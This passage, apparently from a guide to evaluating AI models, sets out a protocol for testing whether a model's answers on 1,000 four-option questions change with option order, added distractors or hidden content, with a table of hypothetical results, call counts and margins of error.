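A protocol for a test of 1,000 four-option questions could combine these ideas. Before the main run, the tester merges duplicate options, sets aside questions whose options refer to one another, and uses a separate set of questions to choose the prompt. The tester then draws 200 questions at random from those that allow all the edits below, and reports how many questions don't allow them. The results in the last column are hypothetical.

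| Step | Questions | Model calls | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in all four rotations | 1,000 | 4,000 | Accuracy 82%; right in all four 75%; flip rate 15% |
| Repeat one order three more times | 200 | 600 | Answer changed on 4% |
| Add an unrelated option at the end | 200 | 200 | Moved between original options on 5% |
| Add a paraphrase of a wrong option at the end | 200 | 200 | That meaning chosen 1 point more often |
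| Split a wrong option, with the second part at the end | 200 | 200 | That category chosen 2 points more often |
| Replace the right answer with "none of the above" | 200 | 200 | Accuracy 58% |
| Hide the question | 200 | 200 | Accuracy 41% |
| Hide the options and grade a free answer | 200 | 400 | Accuracy 63% |

The total is 6,000 calls, six times as many as asking each question once. The last step needs two calls per question because a second model grades the answer.

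The repeats show how often answers change without reordering, which is needed to interpret the flip rate. Four rotations and four identical prompts each give four answers per question, so the two rates are comparable. Here, answers changed on 15% of questions with reordering and 4% without it, so order probably accounts for most of the changes. The added options go at the end so that the original ones keep their letters. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester should also report the change in log-odds, which can reveal shifts too small to change an answer.

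On the full set of 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is at most about 2.4 points at 82% accuracy. On the 200-question sample, it can be as large as 7 points. The tester should calculate the margin from each question's average over the rotations, because the four answers to one question aren't independent.

A tester can still run the most important check with fewer calls. The tester asks each of the 1,000 questions once, in a randomly chosen rotation. For 200 of them, the tester also asks the question once in each of the other three rotations and repeats the first rotation three times. This takes 2,200 calls and gives an accuracy, a flip rate and an estimate of the noise.

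Long lists need a different approach. If a bank sorts customer messages into 77 categories, testing every rotation of the list on 1,000 messages would take 77,000 calls, while testing four random orders per message would take 4,000. The smaller test would miss some messages whose category changes with the order, but it would still show whether the order of the bank's list affects how messages are sorted.
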